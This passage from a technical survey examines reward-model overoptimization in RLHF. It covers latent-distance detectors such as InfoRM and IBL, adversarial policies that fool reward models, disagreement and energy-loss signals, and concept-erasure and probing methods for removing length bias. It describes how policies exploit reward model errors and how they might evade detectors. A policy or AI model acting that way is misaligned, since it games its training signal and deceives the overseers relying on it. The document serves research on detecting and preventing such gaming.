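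Some of this confusion is unavoidable, because the latent code also determines the score. With a linear head, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$r(s) - r(\mu) \le \sigma_r D(s),$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the SFT answers' scores. An answer that scores 4 standard deviations above the SFT average must therefore have a Mahalanobis distance of at least 4, whether it deserves the score or not. In two dimensions the test would flag every such answer. In 128 dimensions the threshold is a distance of about 13, so there is much more room for improvement.

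Miao and colleagues answer this concern with experiments in which the policy's normal answers stayed near the SFT cluster and policies with a low MOP still beat the SFT model in GPT-4's comparisons. Real improvement was therefore possible without leaving the usual region of the latent space. But these were chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning mostly changed how they answered ordinary requests. A policy that learned a new skill, such as working through long proofs, might move much further from its SFT model without being overoptimized.

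Minimizing the MOP is also not a sensible goal, since a policy that never learns anything would keep its MOP near 1%. In the 2025 paper, the MOP rose on the harmlessness prompts when $\gamma$ was below 0.1 and stayed low at all values from 0.1 upward, so it could be used to rule out penalties that were too weak but not to identify one that was too strong. Miao and colleagues recommend 0.1 because it leaves the policy more room to explore, and it also gave the best win rate.

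### Reward models without a bottleneck

Miao and colleagues argue that the outlier signal depends on compression. In a t-SNE plot of a standard reward model's hidden states, the answers are more dispersed, and some outliers are not overoptimized. Both papers conclude that the signal is specific to InfoRM. They report that it appears in InfoRM at every latent size and $\beta$ they tried, but they tested this only on Anthropic's harmlessness prompts.

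A t-SNE plot is weak evidence for such a comparison because the technique distorts distances between groups, so an answer that looks isolated on the plot may not be isolated in the original space. In the 2025 paper, straight-line distances for overoptimized and normal answers overlapped heavily even in InfoRM's own latent space, and cosine distance, which compares only the directions of vectors, was close to zero for nearly all answers. Only Mahalanobis distance separated the groups clearly. It might therefore also reveal a signal in the hidden states of a standard reward model, but the paper does not report it for that model.

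Such a test would be harder to run on a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions than on InfoRM's 128-dimensional representation. Inverting the sample covariance matrix of the hidden state requires more than 4,096 SFT answers, and a stable estimate requires many more. InfoRM's smaller size might therefore explain part of the difference, even if its bottleneck has not isolated what people prefer.

### Training against the detector

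IBL penalizes a policy during training for answers with unusual latent codes in InfoRM. This removes overoptimized answers with unusual codes, but not those with normal ones. InfoRM gives two answers with the same latent code the same score and the same distance, even if one contains an invented fact, so the detector cannot catch errors that the encoder does not represent.

The penalty is also relatively weak in the direction that earns the most reward. By the inequality above, a linear head allows a score gain of up to $\sigma_r D$ at distance $D$, which the penalty reduces to $(\sigma_r - \gamma)D$. If $\sigma_r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, each further unit of distance in this direction still adds 0.9. IBL therefore reduces the gain here without capping it, and mainly restrains movement that earns little reward. InfoRM's nonlinear head may behave differently, and a policy can't produce text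 for every possible code, but IBL still isn't guaranteed to stop a policy from exploiting an error that earns a high reward.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) trains a policy to find reward model errors by rewarding it for answers that one reward model scores above the SFT average and another scores low. The policy fooled three leading reward models more than 80% of the time, with answers that had faults such as missing punctuation or random text in the middle. It did not have to evade a detector, so this does not test IBL. A comparable test of IBL would reward a policy for high InfoRM scores and low Mahalanobis distances, then ask people to judge the answers.

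The same experiments suggest that ordinary overoptimization may be less conspicuous than the failures GPT-4 was used to detect. In a simulation with a gold reward model, Bukharin and colleagues also trained a policy on the usual objective for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. They counted an answer as a severe failure if its proxy score was above the SFT average but its gold score was more than 1.96 standard deviations below the SFT average. This policy produced such failures at a rate of only 1.3% on test prompts, compared with 100% for the adversarial policy. If most of the harm from overoptimization is milder than this, a detector that finds only extreme answers will miss much of it.

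### Disagreement and energy loss

Disagreement between reward models is another warning sign of overoptimization, and measuring it doesn't require a bottleneck. In the same simulation, Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models on the same gold labels with different random seeds. The correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05 on the SFT model's answers, where disagreement was almost useless for predicting quality, and −0.70 on the adversarial policy's answers.

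Latent distance may follow the same pattern, separating extreme failures well but ranking ordinary answers poorly. Bukharin and colleagues concluded that penalizing disagreement throughout training would add noise, so they used disagreement to find bad answers instead. Each round, they added about 1,000 pairs to the reward model's training data, with the bad answer as the rejected one. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies could then train for three times as many steps as with conventional reward models before overoptimization appeared.

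Disagreement between two reward models cannot reveal a bias they share. If they learn from the same preference data, both may favour long answers and so agree on a padded one. InfoRM also misses padding when its encoder represents it as a normal part of a good answer.

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* examines another signal, the policy's energy loss, which is roughly the drop in the size of the internal vector as it passes through the language model's final layer. Energy loss rose throughout reinforcement learning and rose excessively in overoptimized answers. The paper adds a penalty on this increase to PPO and reports better results than with a KL penalty or a length penalty. Since the measurement does not use the reward model's representation, it might detect failures that InfoRM's encoder misses.

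The paper proves that, under certain conditions, higher energy loss comes with a lower upper bound on the mutual information between an answer and its context, and concludes that answers become less relevant to the prompt. The theorem does not establish that conclusion on its own, because an upper bound can fall while the mutual information stays the same. As with latent distance, it is also hard to tell harmful changes from harmless ones using energy loss. It rises during ordinary training too, so a developer must decide how much of an increase is excessive.

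## Whether removed information can still be recovered

Latent outliers, benchmark accuracy and answer lengths are indirect evidence about what a reward model's hidden state contains. A more direct test is to train a new classifier (a probe) to predict the supposedly removed attribute from the finished representation. Such probes have repeatedly recovered attributes that seemed to be gone from text classifiers and word vectors. There is much less evidence of this kind for reward models.

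### Training a probe after removal

The test has four steps:

1. Finish the removal and freeze the reward model, so that its hidden states can no longer change.
2. Compute hidden states for new answers and label them with the attribute, for example which answer in each pair is longer.
3. Train probes of increasing capacity on some of these data, starting with logistic regression and moving on to kernel classifiers and deeper networks.
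4. Measure the probes' accuracy on the remaining answers and compare the best result with chance.

Chance is the accuracy of always guessing the more common value, which is 50% for an evenly split attribute. Detecting a small difference from chance requires a large test set. With 2,000 test pairs, the standard error at 50% accuracy is 1.1 percentage points, so a result of 52% could be luck.

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) defines removal relative to a class of classifiers, because a stronger probe may recover information that others miss. An attribute is guarded against a class if no classifier in it can predict the attribute from the hidden state better than chance. A small neural network may still be able to predict an attribute that is guarded against every linear classifier.

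### An adversary at chance

An adversary's failure during training is weak evidence that the information has been removed. In the earlier one-dimensional example of gradient reversal, the hidden state is $h = ub$ and the adversary's log-odds are $vh$. The adversary gets every answer right when $u$ and $v have the same sign, and every answer wrong when they have opposite signs. As $u$ and $v$ spiral around zero, their signs agree roughly half the time, so the adversary's average accuracy is about 50%. But $u$ is almost never exactly zero, so a probe trained on the frozen hidden state would be right every time.

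Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found a milder version of this in real text classifiers. They trained networks to predict a tweet's sentiment, or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to predict the author's race, gender or age from the network's internal vector. The race labels were predicted from location and dialect. After training, they froze the network and trained a new attacker with the same architecture as the adversary. Each attribute was evenly split, so chance accuracy was 50%.

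| Task and attribute | Attacker's accuracy without adversarial training | Attacker's accuracy after adversarial training | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 → 64.7 |
| Mention, race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 → 81.5 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 → 75.6 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 → 72.5 |

The adversary's own accuracy was around 50% in every case. Adversarial training removed some information about race but very little about gender, where the attacker's accuracy fell only from 10.1 to 8.5 points above chance.

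Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary by giving it up to 8,000 hidden units, increasing its weight in the loss, and using several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the recovery of race in the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%, but no setting worked best for every attribute, and none stopped the leak entirely. With ten adversaries, the network could not learn its main task. Periodically restarting the adversary from random weights did not help further, so the cycling in the one-dimensional example probably does not fully explain the leak.

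On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker recovered race 59.7% of the time instead of 56.0%. This is a concern for reward models, because reinforcement learning produces answers unlike those in the preference data. Elazar and Goldberg also found rarer words in the tweets whose writers' race the attackers consistently identified. Such words appear too seldom in training for the adversary to have much effect on how the network represents them.

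The same caution applies to DIR's estimator, which also trains alongside the network it is meant to check.

### Word vectors after projection

Projection can also remove less information than it appears to. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two sets of word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. Other researchers had modified both sets to reduce gender stereotypes. For one set, they had computed a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she", then removed the component along that direction from the vector of every word that is not inherently gendered. For the other, they had trained the vectors to concentrate gender in the last coordinate, which users could discard.

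Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words with the strongest original gender association, trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the rest. The classifier recovered the original association for 88.9% of the test words in the projected vectors, compared with 98.3% before projection. In the other set it reached 96.5%, compared with 98.7% for ordinary vectors. Even without labels, a clustering algorithm split the 1,000 most biased words in the projected set into two groups that matched gender 92.5% of the time.

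Gender can still be recovered from word embeddings after projection because words with similar gender associations stay close to each other. For example, "nurse" is no longer especially close to explicitly feminine words, but it remains close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Similarly, removing the direction that best distinguishes long answers from short ones may leave information about other signs of length, such as headings or a closing summary.

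The classifier in this experiment was nonlinear, so its success does not show whether the remaining information was linear or nonlinear. Ravfogel and colleagues' iterative null-space projection (INLP) removes linear information. It trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and repeats both steps on the result until no linear classifier does better than chance.

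On a common set of word vectors, a linear classifier initially separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. Much of the information about gender therefore survived in a form that linear classifiers could not use.

Ravfogel and colleagues also warn that an attribute guarded across a whole dataset can still be readable in part of it. For example, gender might be readable among biographies of nurses even if it is unreadable across all biographies. In a reward model, length could likewise be readable only among answers to programming questions, and a policy can learn to write longer answers to those questions alone.

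### What equal averages guarantee

INLP's 35 rounds may be unnecessary even for linear removal. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) projected out the difference between the class averages just once. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it disturbed the rest of the vectors less.

A theorem explains why one projection can be enough. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, showed that no linear predictor can do better than the best constant prediction if and only if every class has the same average vector. The result holds for the convex losses ordinarily used to train classifiers, including that of logistic regression. One half of the proof is short. Let $b$ be the attribute, $L$ a convex loss, and $\mu$ the average that all classes share. For any linear predictor $a \cdot h + k$,

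$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(a \cdot h + k,\; b)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(a \cdot \mu + k,\; b)\big].$$

This is Jensen's inequality applied within each class. The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that gives the same output for every answer, so using $h$ does not lower the loss. If the averages differ, a small weight along the difference between them does lower it.

The difference-of-means projection that Fein and colleagues applied to reward models therefore has this guarantee on the examples used to compute the direction. LEACE also makes the class means equal, and does so with the smallest average squared change to the vectors.

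The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose that after projection, one coordinate of the hidden state still differs between padded and concise answers, which are equally common. The coordinate is normally distributed with mean 0 in both classes, but its standard deviation is 2 for padded answers and 1 for concise ones. The best-fitting logistic regression on this coordinate predicts a 50% chance of padding for every answer.

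A probe that uses the absolute value does better. The two distributions have equal density at about ±1.36. If the probe labels every answer beyond those points as padded, it identifies 50% of the padded answers and 83% of the concise ones, for 66% accuracy overall.

Even a one-sided threshold at 1.36 classifies 58% of cases correctly. This threshold is a linear classifier, although minimizing the logistic loss would never produce it. Equal averages therefore do not fully satisfy Ravfogel and colleagues' definition of linear guarding, which is based on accuracy.

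The area under the curve (AUC), another common measure, also does not show the difference. AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. Here a linear probe has an AUC of exactly 0.5, the same as guessing, because both distributions are symmetric around 0.

### How unequal spread could reach the reward

A linear score head on this hidden state gives both classes the same average score, but the remaining difference can still do harm. This follows from simple arithmetic, and no experiment has measured the effect in a reward model. Suppose the values in the example are the scores themselves. A padded answer then outscores a concise one in exactly half of random pairs, and padding has zero correlation with score. But 6.7% of padded answers score above 3, compared with 0.13% of concise ones, a ratio of about 50 to 1.

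Selection depends on these high scores. If a language model writes 32 padded and 32 concise answers, the highest-scoring of the 64 is padded about 98% of the time. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a similar effect, because at the optimum it multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the average multiplier is $e^{2} \approx 7.4$ for padded answers and $e^{0.5} \approx 1.6$ for concise ones. If half of the SFT model's answers are padded, about 82% of the trained policy's answers are padded.

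Comparing the spread of scores for padded and unpadded answers, or the share of padded answers among the top scorers, would reveal this problem, which average scores, pairwise preferences and correlations would miss. A wider spread isn't always an error. If padded answers really vary more in quality, the best of them may deserve their high scores. The size of the effect depends on the tails of the score distributions, and real scores may not be normally distributed.

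A nonlinear head, such as the small network in InfoRM, could also turn the difference in spread into a difference in average score, as the squaring head did in the earlier projection example.

### Erasing nonlinear traces

One way to remove nonlinear information is to add nonlinear features, such as squares and products of the coordinates, and perform linear removal on the larger set. Kernel methods do this efficiently because a kernel gives the dot product of two vectors in the larger feature space without constructing that space. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues used kernels to remove gender from word and sentence representations in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022). After ordinary linear removal, a kernel classifier could still identify gender with over 99% accuracy. Removal in the kernel's feature space prevented classifiers with the same kernel from recovering gender, but classifiers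 with other kernels could still recover it.

For example, suppose a coordinate is 1 or −1 with equal probability in one class. In the other class, it is 0 three quarters of the time and otherwise 2 or −2 with equal probability. Both classes have an average of 0 and an average square of 1, so by the theorem above, logistic regression on the coordinate and its square learns nothing about the class. A more flexible classifier can identify the class every time, because the two classes have no values in common.

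*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) tries to make the whole distribution of vectors match across classes, but describes nonlinear erasure as still largely an open problem. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) removed gender from short biographies and race from tweets, then trained several nonlinear classifiers to recover the removed information and reported the highest accuracy. With the best earlier method, that accuracy was still 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, depending on the data and on whether the language model had been fine-tuned.

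With their own method, Obliviator, predictions of the attribute were close to chance in all these tests. Obliviator trains an encoder to minimize the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up the squared covariances between many nonlinear functions of the representation and of the attribute. With a suitable kernel, the HSIC is zero only if the two are independent. Between rounds of training, Obliviator rearranges the representation to make information about the main task easier to preserve.

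Removing the information lowered accuracy on the main task by widely varying amounts. Removing race from tweets had little effect on sentiment or mention prediction when Obliviator could use the task labels, but removing gender from BERT's representations made professions much harder to predict. The loss was smaller with larger language models, and with DeepSeek-7B it was mild if the method had the profession labels. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off depends partly on how a particular model has mixed the two kinds of information. The trade-off also worsened when they sampled the tweets so that race and sentiment were correlated. Preference data in which better answers tend to be longer would pose a similar problem.

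*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) presents a method that reduces this drawback. An encoder compresses the representation into a code, and a decoder reconstructs the original from the code and the attribute's label. The code doesn't need to contain the label because the decoder receives it separately, and an HSIC term penalizes statistical dependence between the code and the label. The table shows results for the biographies. Always guessing "male" would give a gender accuracy of 53.7%, and always guessing the most common profession would give a profession accuracy of about 30%. The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions with and without profession labels, at roughly the same gender accuracy.

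| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Profession accuracy with Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56 | 74 | 56–61 |
| GPT-2 | 58 | 70 | 56–65 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 57 | 76 | 50–70 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63 | 81 | 66–74 |

The test was fairly demanding because the probes had five hidden layers, and the researchers trained each one three times and reported the highest gender accuracy. But they ran every method with five random seeds and reported the seed with the best trade-off, so a typical run may have a worse one. For Llama, the probes still predicted gender with accuracy about 9 points above chance.

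Simai and colleagues prove that if the code is independent of the attribute and the decoder reconstructs every input perfectly, the code retains as much information about the input as any code independent of the attribute can. Like CARD's theorem, the proof assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute.

To test what happens when the assumption fails, the researchers simulated data with three content coordinates and correlated the first with the attribute. As they strengthened the correlation, the attribute stayed unreadable and the other two coordinates remained almost intact, but more of the first was lost. The same problem appeared in real data in their experiment on toxic text. A prompt's topic alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, so no method could reduce toxicity prediction to chance without losing information about the topic.

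Akbari et al. and Simai et al. tested their methods on classification tasks, not reward models. Applying either method to a reward model would require a new score head, because the old head's weights would not fit the new representation. If developers trained the new head on the same biased preferences, it would use whatever information about the attribute remained.

### Linear probes in five reward models

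Fein and colleagues ran a version of the fresh-probe test on the five reward models whose directions they edited. They trained a logistic regression classifier to detect each bias from the final hidden states, projected out the direction it had learned, and trained a second classifier on what remained. The table gives the AUC of both classifiers.

| Reward model | Length | Position | Hedging | Agreement with wrong or right suggestions | Writing style |
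|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.837 → 0.608 | 0.653 → 0.516 | 0.812 → 0.525 | 0.491 → 0.534 | 0.732 → 0.537 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.996 → 0.509 | 0.888 → 0.539 | 1.000 → 0.546 | 0.606 → 0.378 | 0.659 → 0.536 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.999 → 0.587 | 0.642 → 0.516 | 0.869 → 0.524 | 0.613 → 0.489 | 0.669 → 0.621 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 1.000 → 0.655 | 0.935 → 0.524 | 0.931 → 0.561 | 0.771 → 0.455 | 0.723 → 0.535 |
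| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.000 → 0.770 | 0.889 → 0.511 | 1.000 → 0.516 | 0.566 → 0.511 | 0.850 → 0.534 |

The newer reward models represented length almost perfectly, even though their developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers. After one direction was removed, another linear classifier could barely recover position or hedging. Length could still be recovered to varying degrees, most of all in the smallest Skywork model.

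Fein and colleagues take that model's result to mean that the model encodes length along several directions. They may be right, but the result also depends on which direction was removed. Their test removed the direction that logistic regression had learned, whereas their score edits removed the difference of means. By the theorem above, removing the difference of means leaves logistic regression nothing to learn on the same examples, however many directions encode length. The AUC of 0.770 therefore doesn't show how much linear information remained after the score edits.

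The table also supports the researchers' division between low-complexity and high-complexity biases less than they claim. They class writing style as high-complexity, but removing one direction lowered its AUC to about 0.54 in four of the five models. In three of them, style was then harder to recover than length, which they class as low-complexity.

The results for agreement are harder to interpret. Both classes consist of cases where the reward model followed the user, and the probe had to tell whether the model was wrong to do so. An AUC well below 0.5, such as 0.378, could mean that the probe's predictions were systematically reversed, in which case information remains. It could also be noise, which can't be ruled out because the table gives no margins of error.

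This test used only linear probes. As the unequal-spread example shows, a linear probe can have an AUC near 0.5 even when a nonlinear probe would easily find a difference, and that difference could affect which answers score highest.

### When a probe reads something else

Probes can also exaggerate how much of an attribute remains. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar et al., 2022) argues that a probe for one concept is likely to use other features correlated with that concept, even when the concept's own features would suffice. Removing whatever the probe uses can then damage useful content while leaving part of the concept in place.

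In the earlier example of preference pairs, the better answer was also the longer one 62% of the time. If a hidden state recorded only which answer is better, a probe could still use it to guess which answer is longer with 62% accuracy. A developer who kept removing information until the probe's accuracy fell to 50% would be removing information about quality.

Carefully chosen test data can separate the two explanations. Elazar and Goldberg trained classifiers on tweets in which race and sentiment were correlated, but they trained and tested the attacker on balanced data, so it could not predict race from sentiment alone. For a reward model, the equivalent is a set of pairs in which the better answer is the longer one exactly half the time, so that a probe cannot use information about quality alone to predict which answer is longer.

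Balancing the data can also help identify what to remove. In a refinement of INLP, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each gender classifier on biographies from a single profession, so that it could not rely on profession to predict gender. A developer could similarly look for the length direction among answers of equal quality, as long as the quality judgements did not come from annotators who favoured length.

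### A test for InfoRM, DIR and ODIN

The results described earlier for InfoRM, DIR and ODIN don't show how well a newly trained nonlinear probe could read length from the frozen representations. A direct comparison would start by training a reward model with each method, along with a standard reward model, from the same language model and preference data.

The input to the probe should differ for each model. For InfoRM, it should be the latent code, including its average before random noise is added. For DIR, it should be the difference between the two hidden states, which DIR's estimator used in training. ODIN's hidden state keeps length by design, so its probe should use the quality scores of the two answers to test whether they reveal which one is longer.

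The test pairs should come from new prompts and be balanced so that quality does not predict length. The probes should range from logistic regression to networks deeper than DIR's estimator, with several random starts for each. Testing the standard reward model would show how accurately probes can predict length without removal, and shuffling the labels would show how accurate they can be by chance. Probes for quality on the same representations would measure how much useful information each method had lost. Repeating the test on answers from policies trained with reinforcement learning would show whether removal still works on the kind of text those policies learn to write.

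Two further measurements would help show whether the information that probes detect can affect the reward. Researchers could train a new score head on each frozen representation, using labels that reward only length. Its accuracy would show how much length bias a head of that kind could learn. They could also pad answers without changing their content and measure how the original head's scores change. If probes can read length but padding has no effect, the original head does not use it, though later training could change that. If padding consistently raises or lowers the score, the representation still carries information about padding, even if no trained probe detected it.
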